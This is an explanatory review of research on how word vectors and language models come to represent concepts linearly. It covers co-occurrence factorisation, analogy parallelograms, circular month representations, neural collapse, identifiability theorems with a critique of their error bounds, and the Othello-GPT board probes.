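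In this model, the logarithmic table for words with d attributes needs at most d + 1 dimensions, however many words there are, and the parallelograms are exact. Korchinski and colleagues compared the logarithmic and raw tables on Wikipedia with a standard set of 19,544 analogies, and the logarithmic table did better. Language models also use logarithms, since the scores that enter softmax are log probabilities up to a constant.

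Earlier theory had connected analogies with co-occurrence. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives conditions on PMI under which analogies hold exactly, and *Analogies Explained* (2019) proves the linear relationship with explicit error terms. The attribute model also explains an odd result from 2020, when Chiang and colleagues deleted every sentence that contained both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen" and found that the analogies still held. The gender of "king" affects how often it appears near thousands of other words, and the sentences that reflect this remained in the corpus. With eight attributes, the model has 256 words and 65,536 cells. Removing every pair that differs only in gender changes 256 cells, or 0.4%, which barely moves the leading eigenvectors. When Korchinski and colleagues deleted such pairs from the Wikipedia table, accuracy fell only slightly.

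Real words are less tidy than this. "Bank" has several unrelated meanings, and some attributes depend on others. A parallelogram is also weak evidence about where a structure came from, because parallelograms appear whenever a representation is a sum of separate parts, whether or not those parts relate to meaning. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes networks trained on sequences of digits, in which the vector for 2 1 7, minus the vector for 3 1 0, plus the vector for 3 5 0, should lie closest to the vector for 2 5 7. Analogies of this type worked in 99.2% of cases. The paper attributes this to the representation being a sum of parts, each standing for one digit in one position.

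### Months, years and maps

The same mechanism gives a different shape to properties that vary continuously. For example, we can reuse the similarities from the birds and trees for the four seasons, with 1 for a season and itself, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0.2 for opposite ones. The leading pattern is again the same for all four words, with eigenvalue 2.2. The next two patterns both have eigenvalue 0.8 and, in the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, are (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1). If we use these two patterns as coordinates and ignore scale, winter is at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), so the seasons lie on a circle in the correct order.

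Karkada and colleagues prove in general that if the co-occurrence of two words depends only on the distance between them in time or space, the eigenvectors are waves. For a cycle such as the months, the two slowest waves are a sine and a cosine, which together trace a circle. Years have a beginning and an end, so they form an open curve, and the faster waves add ripples to it. For places, the leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, and a linear probe can combine them to recover latitude and longitude. Each additional wave makes the estimate more precise.

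The researchers found these shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of a large language model. For the months and years, the measured curves closely matched their formulas. The 48 contiguous US states are unevenly spaced, so there they calculated the prediction numerically and found good qualitative agreement. (Whether a circle is as readable as a direction is a separate question.)

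The circle doesn't depend on sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues took a table of how often 25,000 words appear near each other in Wikipedia, erased the entries for pairs of months, and computed vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, though the analysis left out "May". The rest of the vocabulary is enough to order the months because, for example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" more often near "August". A handful of strongly seasonal words was sufficient, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

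This suggests that the circle comes largely from how people write about the year, and that many methods that compress word statistics would find it. But a language model, unlike word2vec, can also use context. When a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the language model's arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer. The theory deals with fixed word vectors and does not cover this use of context.

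### From neighbouring words to the next token

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, extend the factorisation argument to language models. Their table has a row for each token and a column for each context. A cell is 1 if the token ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average from its cells. Because rows and columns now stand for different things, the patterns come in pairs, one for tokens and one for contexts. Each pair has a singular value, the counterpart of the eigenvalue, which measures how much of the table the pair accounts for.

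They show that long training aligns both the output vectors and the context representations f(x) with the leading patterns of this table. In a small dataset of sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is", followed by a plant or an animal, the first pattern separated plants from animals and the second separated mammals from other animals. The argument assumes that each f(x) can take any value, which ignores the transformer that computes it, and that the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. The second assumption is false for real models, whose vocabularies have many times more tokens than their vectors have dimensions.

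Singular values also determine the order of learning. In a simplified version of the problem that uses squared error instead of cross-entropy, the time at which a pattern appears is inversely proportional to its singular value, so a pattern with twice the value appears in half the time. Consistent with this, a two-layer transformer trained on the plants and animals had learned the two broad groups after 20 passes through the data and learned finer properties, such as living in water, between passes 40 and 200. Saphra and Lopez had already observed a similar order in an older type of network, which learned parts of speech before topics (*Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, 2018).

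Most individual patterns do not match anything a person would name. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found readable groups only when they combined the signs of the five to seven leading patterns, so one group might contain all words that are positive on the first pattern, negative on the second, and so on. In a 1,000-word vocabulary from simple children's stories, these groups included past-tense verbs, prepositions and proper names. In Wikipedia text, they included months, numbers and units of measurement. This fits the earlier point that training leaves the choice of coordinates partly open. The statistical mechanism better explains why related words end up close together than why a single number in the network should stand for a single concept.

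### Contexts that occur only once

The argument so far relies on contexts that share continuations. If "She poured the tea into the" and "He filled the" each occur before both "cup" and "mug", the shared next words make the representations of the two contexts more similar. But a context of several hundred tokens almost certainly occurs only once in the training text, so it has only one observed continuation. If one such context precedes "cup" and a similar one precedes "mug", nothing in Zhao and Thrampoulidis's table links them.

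In 2020, Papyan and colleagues described neural collapse in image classifiers that they had trained until the error on the training data was almost zero. All images with the same label ended up at the same point in the last layer, and the points for different labels were equally far apart, so "car" was as far from "truck" as from "dog". A language model that collapsed in the same way would place a context that precedes "cup" as far from one that precedes "mug" as from one that precedes "carburettor". These distances would not reflect any similarity of meaning between different continuations, yet language models plainly do represent such similarities.

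*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) investigated this conflict with artificial languages. The simplest has two colours and four shapes, which combine into eight labels such as "red circle". Each of the 800 training examples consists of a unique identification number, a variant of a colour and a variant of a shape. For instance, the network is given 768, "dark red", "small circle" and has to predict "red circle". The number ensures that no input occurs with two labels. The network never receives the plain word "red", and the loss treats "red circle" and "red square" as no more alike than "red circle" and "blue star".

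The researchers trained transformers of various sizes and regularly measured the similarity between the last-layer representations of every pair of examples. They compared the results with two ideal tables. In one, the similarity of two examples is the number of attributes they share, which is 2, 1 or 0. In the other, which corresponds to neural collapse, the similarity is 1 for pairs with the same label and 0 for all other pairs.

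Early in training, the representations matched the first table, and in some networks the correlation was close to 1. At pass 30, a red circle was more similar to a red square than to a blue star. This structure later faded, and by pass 10,000 the largest network had moved towards the collapsed table. Larger networks showed both phases more strongly, so a shortage of dimensions can't explain the early structure. The result held when the researchers excluded pairs of examples with the same label, so it doesn't merely reflect the grouping of those examples.

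Next-token prediction probably produces concepts because parts of inputs repeat, even though whole inputs never do. "Dark red" occurs in many examples, and it precedes the same four labels as "light red". Correcting the network on one "dark red" example changes the representations of all the others. The number 768 occurs only once, so the network takes longer to learn to use it. Zhao and colleagues support this kind of explanation with a much simpler network that only adds up one vector per input token. They prove that, from a suitable random start, its first training step moves the representations towards the shared-attribute table, provided that each label has more than one example. With further training, the network kept the semantic structure unless it scaled every representation to the same length, in which case it eventually collapsed.

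Results were similar for two more complicated languages. In one, the subject and verb of a sentence together determined which objects could follow. In the other, the relevant word depended on the sentence's tree structure, and the semantic phase came later. Networks with only 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of the structure to the end.

Real language models probably stay closer to the early phase. Collapse requires a near-zero loss on the training data, which means memorising the continuation of each context. Zhao and colleagues gave their networks the same 800 examples 10,000 times, whereas developers show a large model most of its training text only once or a few times. On text a model has not seen, the loss stays above zero even if the predictions match the true frequencies, as in the tea example. Zhao and colleagues leave open how their results apply to training on fresh text. They also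 point out that very short contexts, such as the first three words of a document, recur with different continuations. These could help a model form its first semantic distinctions, or they could be too small a share of the training signal to matter.

### How a concept gets a single direction

A network can group similar contexts without having a direction for a concept. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) calculate how such directions form during training, again with shape and colour as the two concepts. They subtract the average representation of red circles from that of red squares, and do the same for blue circles and squares. If the two differences are parallel, with a cosine similarity of 1, shape has the same direction in both colours. A shape probe trained only on red objects will then tend to work on blue ones too.

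Yang and colleagues obtain an exact formula for this similarity throughout the training of a two-layer network without non-linear functions. What makes the two differences diverge is any part of the data that depends on the combination of shape and colour. Let ν be the strength of that part divided by the strength of the shape signal, with one value for the inputs and one for the targets. At the end of training, the similarity is

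α = (1 − √(ν_input ν_target)) / (1 + √(ν_input ν_target)).

If ν is 0.5 for the inputs and 0.08 for the targets, the square root of their product is 0.2, and the similarity is 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67. If either ν is 0, the similarity is 1. Labels that state shape and colour separately have a target ν of 0, so they lead to perfectly parallel directions. In next-token prediction, each target is one token drawn from a distribution, and Yang and colleagues note that ν for these targets can be considerable. Under this theory, a language model's concept directions could stay somewhat inconsistent across contexts even after unlimited training.

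The similarity may peak before training ends. When the shape signal is stronger and the initial weights are small, it rises close to 1 before falling to its final value. The smaller the initial weights, the longer it stays near 1, so training may well stop before the decline begins. As in the experiment with coloured shapes, the structure is tidiest partway through training. In deeper networks, the directions end up more nearly parallel if the targets separate the two concepts better than the inputs do. Experiments with small image networks confirmed the predicted effects of depth and initial weights.

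Applying a non-linear function, however, never makes positively aligned differences more parallel and generally makes them less so, at least for the two kinds the proofs cover, one of which sets negative values to zero. In networks that use that function, the outcome also depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. Yang and colleagues conjecture that this may help with next-token prediction, where the targets are noisy but the text before them is highly structured.

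They tested the weakening effect on Gemma 4 with 18 bilingual concepts, each with 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre". They switched off the non-linear function in the feed-forward part just before the representation they were measuring. The differences between the paired words became more parallel for all 18 concepts, and probes generalised as well as before or better for 17 of them, with an average accuracy gain of about one percentage point. But they ran this test on a finished model. The evidence that similarity rises and then falls during training comes from the equations and from small networks that were not trained to predict text.

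## Can it be proved that prediction recovers the concepts behind the text?

Word statistics can explain why "tea" ends up near "coffee" and why the months form a circle, but they don't show that a network represents the concepts behind a particular text, such as whether a reviewer liked the film. Liu and colleagues try to prove that it does in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (ICLR 2026). Their theorem concerns identifiability, the question of whether observed data determine hidden quantities, up to some stated ambiguity. Under the theorem's conditions, if a model predicts text perfectly, its final representation is approximately a linear function of the log-posteriors of the concepts that produced the text.

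### The derivation

The theorem adopts the latent-variable standard, in which text comes from hidden concepts and z is one full combination of their values, such as "positive, past tense, about a film". The concepts may depend on each other in any way, but once z is known, the context x gives no further information about the next token y. It follows that

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | z) p(z | x), where the sum runs over every combination z.

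The proof sets this equal to the softmax formula, on the assumption that the model's predictions match the true probabilities.

1. Taking logarithms gives f(x)·w(y) − ln(softmax total) = ln p(y | x).
2. By Bayes' rule, ln p(y | x) = ln p(z | x) + ln p(y | z) − ln p(z | x, y) for any z. The proof averages this over all combinations, weighting each by p(z | y), its probability given the next token alone.
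3. The proof then subtracts the same equation for a reference token y₀. The softmax total is the same for both tokens, so it cancels:

f(x)·(w(y) − w(y₀)) = Σ [p(z | y) − p(z | y₀)] ln p(z | x) + constant − error

4. Repeating step 3 for as many tokens as f(x) has dimensions gives enough equations to solve for f(x):

f(x) = A [ln p(z | x)] + b − error

The square brackets hold a list of log-posteriors, one for each combination. The matrix A and the vector b are the same for every context. The error comes from the last term in step 2, which contains the posterior given both the context and the next token. Up to this point the algebra is exact, and the rest of the proof is meant to show that the error is negligible.

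Step 4 needs the diversity condition, which requires the differences between output vectors to point in enough independent directions. A model with 4,096 dimensions needs 4,097 tokens, including the reference token, so that the 4,096 differences from the reference are linearly independent. This is a safe assumption because weights that start out random almost never end up exactly dependent. *Concept Component Analysis*, a 2026 follow-up by several of the same researchers, checked it in three Pythia models by picking the most independent tokens from a large random sample. Their differences spanned nearly the whole space, and only the last few directions were very weak.

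### A single concept

Suppose for now that the error is zero and that the only concept is whether the reviewer liked the film. A then has just two columns, a(positive) and a(negative). "The film was slow" might give a posterior of 0.1 for a positive opinion, and "The film was slow, but I have bought tickets to see it again" might give 0.9. Between the first context and the second, ln p(positive) rises from −2.30 to −0.11, and ln p(negative) falls by the same amount. The representation therefore shifts by

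2.2 × (a(positive) − a(negative)).

Other changes in the posterior move f(x) along the same line. The probabilities p(z | y) add up to 1 for every token, so the differences in step 3 add up to 0, and so do the columns of A. With one binary concept, f(x) then depends only on the log-odds, ln [p(positive) / p(negative)]. Raising p(positive) from 0.5 to 0.9 moves f(x) by 1.1 along the line, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 moves f(x) by 1.2.

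This would unify the three meanings of "linear representation" that Park and colleagues distinguish. Pairs of texts that differ only in the reviewer's opinion would differ along one direction, a linear probe could read the log-odds, and adding a multiple of the direction would have the same effect as changing the posterior. Liu and colleagues present this unification as one of the main benefits of the theorem. For texts with many concepts, they also need to split the posterior of a combination into one factor per concept. They derive this split for contexts that leave almost no doubt about any concept, so strictly speaking the result does not cover a change in probability from 0.1 to 0.9.

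### Removing the error

The proof uses three more conditions to get rid of the error.

Near-invertibility means that the context and the next token together almost determine which combination of concepts produced them. The most likely combination has probability 1 − ε, where ε is close to 0. Earlier proofs of this kind mostly required ε to be exactly 0, which is unrealistic for text because different intentions can lead to the same sentence.

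The total variation condition limits how much a single token reveals. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If 60% of the occurrences of "superb" and 40% of the occurrences of "fine" come from positive reviews, the distance between the two words' sentiment distributions is 0.2. For the tokens in the proof, this distance must shrink faster than 1/|ln ε| as ε goes to 0. Liu and colleagues consider this plausible because each concept can lead to many different tokens, so the posterior should not change much from one token to another.

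Finally, the coverage condition requires that, when the context is known, replacing one of these tokens with another hardly changes the log-probability of any combination.

Under these conditions, the proof bounds the error in each equation of step 3 by about 2 × (total variation distance) × |ln ε|, plus a small term from the coverage condition. The bound treats every unlikely combination as having a probability of about ε. But if a million combinations have a total probability of about ε, many of them must be far less likely than that, so their logarithms are larger in magnitude.

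A more serious problem is that the total variation distance also appears in the signal. The signal in step 3 is Σ [p(z | y) − p(z | y₀)] ln p(z | x), and the condition makes the difference in brackets small. A network learns about a concept from the next token only if the concept affects which token comes next, and under this condition the tokens in question reveal almost nothing about the concept.

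The effect is easy to calculate for one concept and two tokens. Suppose positive and negative opinions are equally common, and a positive opinion leads to "superb" with probability q and to "dreadful" otherwise. For a negative opinion the probabilities are reversed. The table compares a context where the posterior probability of a positive opinion is 0.001 with one where it is 0.999. The "true change" is the change in the log-odds of "superb" against "dreadful", which a perfect model must reproduce.

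| q | Total variation distance | Change according to the log-posterior formula | True change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 13.81 | 13.81 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 11.05 | 4.38 | 6.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.76 | 0.81 | 1.95 |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

From the second row to the last, the error falls from 6.67 to 0.20, consistent with the theorem. But the true change, which the formula is supposed to approximate, also falls, and in the last row the error is more than twice as large as that change. Rescaling the vectors does not help, because it multiplies both by the same factor. The formula is exact only in the first row, where each token comes from a single opinion, which is as far as possible from meeting the total variation condition.

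So the theorem shows that the error becomes small, but not that it becomes small compared with the signal. One lemma in *Concept Component Analysis*, as stated, proves that the signal itself goes to zero under nearly the same conditions, and the main proof then cites this lemma to remove the error. The idea behind the theorem may still be roughly right for tokens that reveal a lot and contexts that leave some doubt. For example, with q = 0.90 and posteriors of 0.1 and 0.9, the formula gives a change of 3.52, while the true change is 3.03.

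Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the total variation condition is hard to verify and suggest that a more general one might replace it. To estimate the bound from real models, they trained 27 probes for different concepts, scaled the outputs to add up to 1, and used the result as a stand-in for the posterior. The product of total variation distance and |ln ε| stayed below 0.09 for every concept. However, they estimated ε at 0.75, using the most clear-cut 5% of cases. The product was small largely because |ln 0.75| is small, whereas the theorem concerns the limit as ε approaches 0. The measurement therefore gives little evidence about whether the conditions hold.

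### What the experiments tested

Liu and colleagues began with artificial data. They generated a few binary hidden variables, converted them into a longer list of observed binary variables, and trained a small network to predict one observed variable from the others. They then used a linear classifier to recover the hidden variables from the network's representation. With three hidden variables, the classifier's accuracy rose as the network received more observed variables, as the theorem predicts, because more observations leave less doubt about the hidden values. The results also held for four to eight hidden variables and for different patterns of dependence between them. The simple network had no attention and filled in a missing value instead of continuing a sequence, so the simulation is a better test of the general idea than of language models.

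The test on real models used 27 concepts from Park and colleagues, each with between 4 and 228 pairs of words. Most are grammatical, such as the change from "accept" to "accepts", and others include male and female, country and capital, and English and French. Each concept was represented by two vectors, the average difference between the representations of its paired words and a linear probe trained to tell the two sides apart. All the vectors were scaled to the same length, and the inner product of every difference with every probe was entered in a 27-by-27 table. If the theory is right, a concept's difference should align with its own probe and much less with the others, so the table should look like the identity matrix, with values near 1 on the diagonal and small values elsewhere.

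The tables did look like this for models from the Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. The tables can't match the identity matrix exactly because some of the concepts overlap. For example, the step from "accept" to "accepted" is the sum of the steps from "accept" to "accepts" and from "accepts" to "accepted". In a stricter test, the researchers computed the differences from one half of the word pairs and trained the probes on the other half. The diagonal remained clear, but it disappeared when they assigned the labels at random. They found the same pattern for eight new concepts, including positive versus negative words and "authentic" versus "fake".

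The table is good evidence that these concepts have consistent directions in the last layer, but weaker evidence for the theorem. Any vectors in which paired words differ consistently would produce the same table, and simple co-occurrence already produces such vectors. The theorem's distinctive prediction is that the representation changes in proportion to the log-odds of a concept. Testing this would require contexts with intermediate posteriors, but each word in these pairs clearly belongs to one side or the other.

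Their third experiment used the probes to grade sparse autoencoders. For each concept, the researchers searched for the feature that best matched the probe's output and measured the Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect linear relationship. They tested three existing kinds of autoencoder and a new one, the structured sparse autoencoder. It has a second set of features with a penalty that encourages them to vary together, because the concepts behind a text may depend on each other. The averages over the 27 concepts on Pythia-2.8B were:

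| Autoencoder | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.707 |
| Batch-top-k | 0.704 |
| p-annealing | 0.762 |
| Structured | 0.771 |

Every average is below 0.8, and the structured version's advantage over p-annealing is smaller than the variation between training runs. Scores for individual concepts vary far more, ranging across the models from 0.24 for country and capital to 0.995 for pronouns and possessives, a category with only four word pairs. A low score could mean that the autoencoder missed the concept or that a probe trained on a few dozen isolated words is a poor estimate of the posterior. The benchmark can't distinguish these explanations because it has no independent measure of the concept.

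Like the proofs of Park and colleagues, the theorem covers only the last layer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that linear concepts in the middle layers sometimes fade before the output.

### Why the hidden variables should be human concepts

The derivation doesn't depend on whether people can understand z. It would also hold for any hidden variables with the right probabilities, including ones nobody has a name for.

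For example, sentiment and tense have four combinations: positive past, positive present, negative past and negative present. We could also describe these with sentiment and a strange second variable that is "yes" for positive past and negative present and "no" for the other two. Both descriptions give the same probabilities for every text, and the theorem has one log-posterior per combination in either case, so it gives no reason to prefer tense to the strange variable.

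The assumption that the context affects the next token only through z also makes z very large. If a story introduces a character called Mrs Abernathy, a good model will later predict "Abernathy" after "Mrs". The hidden variables must therefore include the character's name, and any phone number, line of code or typing habit that the writer might repeat. Some of these are understandable, but they are not what people usually mean by concepts.

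Liu and colleagues argue that the variables should be human concepts because people wrote the text and had already reduced the world to the abstractions they think with. A model of the text should therefore recover those abstractions. They contrast this with image models, which have to learn from raw visual data. This argument about the source of the training data is plausible, and the theorem depends on it. It is more convincing for topics and opinions that writers have in mind than for regularities they follow without noticing, which affect the next token just as much.

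### From combinations to separate concepts

Even if the theorem holds in full, it gives a mixture of concept combinations, not one direction per concept. The number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no concept. Twelve concepts have 4,096 combinations, which equals the number of dimensions in the smaller Olmo 3 model, and twenty have 1,048,576. A matrix with 4,096 rows and a million columns has no inverse, so many different sets of log-posteriors would give the same representation. Liu and colleagues call the linear transformation invertible in the abstract on the conference's website, but not in their full text.

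*Concept Component Analysis* raises a related objection to the earlier theorem. Even undoing the mixture perfectly would give only the log-posteriors of whole combinations of concepts. The posterior of "past tense" is the sum of the probabilities of every combination that includes it, and no linear operation on the logarithms can compute this sum.

The paper's own theorem replaces the list of combinations with a list of separate concepts:

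f(x) ≈ A [ln p(z₁ | x), ln p(z₂ | x), …] + b

Twenty yes-or-no concepts now need 40 entries instead of about a million. But the theorem requires the context alone to determine almost every concept. The argument is that if the context leaves little uncertainty about the concepts, they can't depend on each other much, so the probability of a combination is close to the product of the individual concepts' probabilities.

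This is true of the likely combinations, but the formula also includes the logarithms of very unlikely ones. Suppose a context is sincere and positive with probability 0.999, and otherwise both sarcastic and negative. "Sarcastic" and "negative" each have probability 0.001, so the product of their probabilities is 0.000001, while the true probability of the combination is 0.001. The logarithms of these two numbers differ by 6.9. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the proof uses to measure the difference, is only about 0.008 because it gives little weight to rare combinations.

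To check whether context determines the concepts, the researchers measured the uncertainty left in a linear probe's predictions of each of the 27 concepts. In Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B, it was mostly below 0.15 bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. But the inputs were single words, and the tense of a word like "accepted" is mostly clear from the word itself. In running text, the context often doesn't determine everything that affects the next token. The condition also applies to all the concepts jointly, so even 0.1 bits of uncertainty about each of the 27 could add up to 2.7 bits.

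The paper proposes a practical method for undoing the mixture without labels. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, with two changes based on the theorem. The encoder doesn't set negative values to zero, because log-probabilities are never positive. The sparsity penalty applies to the exponentials of the features, because a log-probability of 0 means that a concept value is certain, not absent.

The best version had an average correlation of about 0.70 to 0.80 with the probes on Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. Sparse autoencoders scored roughly 0.60 to 0.70 in the paper, although the p-annealing autoencoder had scored 0.76 on Pythia-2.8B in the earlier study. On 113 datasets with few training examples, classifiers often did better with these features than with sparse autoencoder features, but the differences were not statistically significant. The features nearly always did better on eight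 tests with altered data, such as translated text or changed names.

Some details suggest that the features are not literally log-probabilities. The theory calls for an exponential function in the penalty, but the researchers used smoother substitutes because the exponential made training unstable. When they limited the range of the representations so that the exponential worked, it gave a correlation of about 0.70, compared with 0.73 for the substitute. They take this as support for the substitute, but it also means that the version closest to the theorem performed worse.

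In a simulation with five binary variables, which have 32 possible combinations, a linear probe recovered the variables with 92.3% accuracy from a representation of only 10 numbers. The new method's features had a correlation of 0.81 with the probes, against 0.64 for a sparse autoencoder. These results support the move from combinations to separate concepts, but the researchers do not claim that the method is guaranteed to find the true concepts. Sparsity guarantees a unique answer only for certain matrices, and they say it is unclear whether A is one of them.

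### The part played by gradient descent

The theorems so far apply to any perfect model, however it was produced. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) attribute linear representations of concepts partly to gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that reduces the loss.

In this model, every concept is binary, and each token has a definite value for each concept. A context determines the next token's value for some concepts but not others. For example, after "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the next word is royal but could be either "king" or "queen".

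The first result assumes that the odds of male to female are the same in every context that leaves gender open. For every such context x, f(x)·(w(queen) − w(king)) then equals f(x)·(w(woman) − w(man)). Two vectors with the same inner product with every such f(x) can differ only in directions in which no f(x) has a component, so the gender differences are parallel apart from those directions. The assumption holds if all concepts are independent, but real concepts rarely are. For instance, far more texts are about kings than about queens, so the odds depend on whether the context is about royalty.

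The second result doesn't need equal odds. If the context establishes that the ruler is a woman, "king" has a probability of 0 in this model. Softmax can approach 0 but never reach it, so training can always lower the loss slightly by pushing the scores of "king" and "queen" further apart. Eventually this separation accounts for most of the difference between their output vectors. The same contexts also push "man" and "woman" apart. Jiang and colleagues prove that in a simplified version of the problem, all such differences end up pointing in the same direction, the one that separates "male" contexts from "female" contexts by the widest margin.

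If training also adjusts the context representations, and all the vectors start at right angles to each other and equal in length, the difference between the context representations ends up in that direction too. The same direction would then work for both reading a concept and changing it. This may help explain why ordinary angles between vectors often seem meaningful in language models, even though the loss does not determine them.

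The proofs cover only a small part of next-token prediction, with two contexts per concept and a simplified loss. The researchers also trained models on data from their full model and found linear representations even with random dependencies between the concepts. Experiments with Llama 2 confirmed some of the theory's predictions. The theory assumes that every token reveals all of its concepts, as in the first row of the table above, which is nearly the reverse of the total variation condition. This assumption excludes ambiguous words such as "bank", but it gives the model a clear way to learn concepts from next tokens. If the account is right, prediction alone does not fully explain the parallel directions, since another training procedure could predict equally well without producing them.

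### Models that predict equally well

A different approach is to ask what two models must have in common if they make the same predictions, without mentioning hidden concepts. Suppose that two models with representations of the same size assign identical probabilities to every token in every context, and that both meet the diversity condition. Step 3 of the derivation then gives the same number for both, so f(x)·(w(y) − w(y₀)) in one model equals the corresponding product in the other. Solving for the second model's representation gives

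f₂(x) = M f₁(x)

with one fixed matrix M for all contexts. Multiplication by M keeps parallel lines parallel, although it can change lengths and angles. If the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, it is parallel in the other as well.

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) extend this kind of result to models that fail the diversity condition. They prove that, under suitable conditions, either all models with the same predictions have a given linear property or none do. This could explain why researchers find similar directions in separately trained models, but not why the property exists at all. Liu and colleagues make a similar criticism, noting that such results relate one model's representations to another's but not to the hidden variables behind the text.

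The result also requires identical predictions, a much stronger condition than equal or nearly equal loss. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues show in *Lessons from Identifiability for Understanding Large Language Models* that models with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of zero or nearly zero can still behave very differently. The paper describes differences in whether a model extends a rule to new kinds of prompt, whether it learns from examples in its context, and how well it responds to further training.

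The loss is an average over the training text. If one kind of context occurs once in ten million tokens, a model can add 10 to its loss there and raise the average by only 0.000001. If a context never occurs, the loss doesn't constrain what the model does with it. Models with identical outputs can also respond differently to further training, because it acts on their internal weights. Reizinger and colleagues therefore suggest that models' abilities in these cases come from inductive biases, the tendency of an architecture and training procedure to favour some solutions over others. Readable concepts could also come from these biases. A concept that matters only in rare contexts has almost no effect on the loss, so a low loss can't guarantee that the model represents it.

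Wang quantifies part of this problem with a theorem that does not assume hidden concepts. By Bayes' rule, a model that predicts tokens from contexts also implies a distribution of contexts for each token. Let δ be the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible value. Wang proves that if δ is small, the implied distributions are close to the true ones for common tokens. Under a further condition on the representations, the distance between two tokens' output vectors then reflects how similar their contexts are. The possible error in this relationship is √(δ/p), where p is the frequency of the rarer token and the difference between contexts is measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

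With an excess loss of 0.0001, the error for a token that makes up 1% of the text can be as large as 0.1. For a token that occurs once in 10,000, it can be as large as 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about that token. The average frequency in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is 0.00002, so for most tokens the guarantee is useful only if the excess loss is much lower than 0.0001.

In a simulation where exact calculation was possible, Wang trained a small transformer on a language with 48 tokens in 16 groups of three synonyms, without giving it any information about the groups. The distances between the groups' output vectors had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the true differences between their contexts, and networks that predicted more accurately recovered those differences better.

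Wang also bounds how much worse a linear probe on f(x) performs than the best possible classifier. The bound depends on the prediction error, on how close together the output vectors for each class are, and on the number of labelled examples. It also depends on how well the label matches the tokens that could come next. After "She travelled to", many likely tokens are place names, so the model's predictions contain evidence for the label "location". For a label that has little to do with which tokens are likely, this last part of the bound stays large, however accurately the model predicts.

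## What do networks learn when the true state of the world is known?

Some researchers generate the training sequences themselves, from a game, a map or a random process. They then know the true state behind every token, which they wouldn't with ordinary text, and can test whether a network that receives only the tokens represents that state. The toy language of coloured shapes worked this way, but its examples were single labels. In the experiments below, the state changes from token to token and the network has to track it.

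### The Othello board

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs already on the board, which may have changed many times since the discs were placed.

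Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token named one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. The network was given no board, colours or rules, yet its top prediction was illegal in just 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training. It had not simply memorised games, since the error rate was still 0.02% when the training data left out every game that opened with C5, a quarter of all possible games.

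Linear probes trained to read each square as black, white or empty got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% or so for an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on the untrained network, so the probe could not have been working out the board from the moves by itself.

To test whether Othello-GPT used its internal representation of the board to predict moves, the researchers edited that representation. They chose a square and adjusted the network's activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. They repeated the edit in each of the following layers, which would otherwise have received information about the old board. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal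 moves it included and legal moves it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method also worked for boards that no legal game can produce, with an average of 0.06 errors instead of 2.59.

The linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, and the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6%. Suppose the network stores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", so that +1 means a black disc on Black's turn and a white disc on White's. To recover the colour, a probe would have to multiply this value by another that represents whose turn it is, which a linear probe cannot do because it only adds weighted values. The relative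 labels also suit the task because they make the rule for legal moves the same for both players. Using the directions found by the probes, the researchers could edit the network's representation of the board by adding a single vector at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per position.

So the network had a readable representation of the board, but not in the terms people had first tried. Nanda and colleagues warn that a network may not use the description that seems sensible to a person.

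Later studies have repeated the finding with other models and stricter baselines. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and matched their representations to the board with up to 99% accuracy without using labels. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses a baseline that predicts the board only from who played on each square and how long ago, without working out any flips. Only accuracy above that baseline is evidence that a network tracks flips. In the paper's replication, the evidence for a board representation was strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels.

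*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reported similar findings for chess. Toshniwal and colleagues had earlier shown that language models could learn to predict legal chess moves, but had not examined the models' internal representations.

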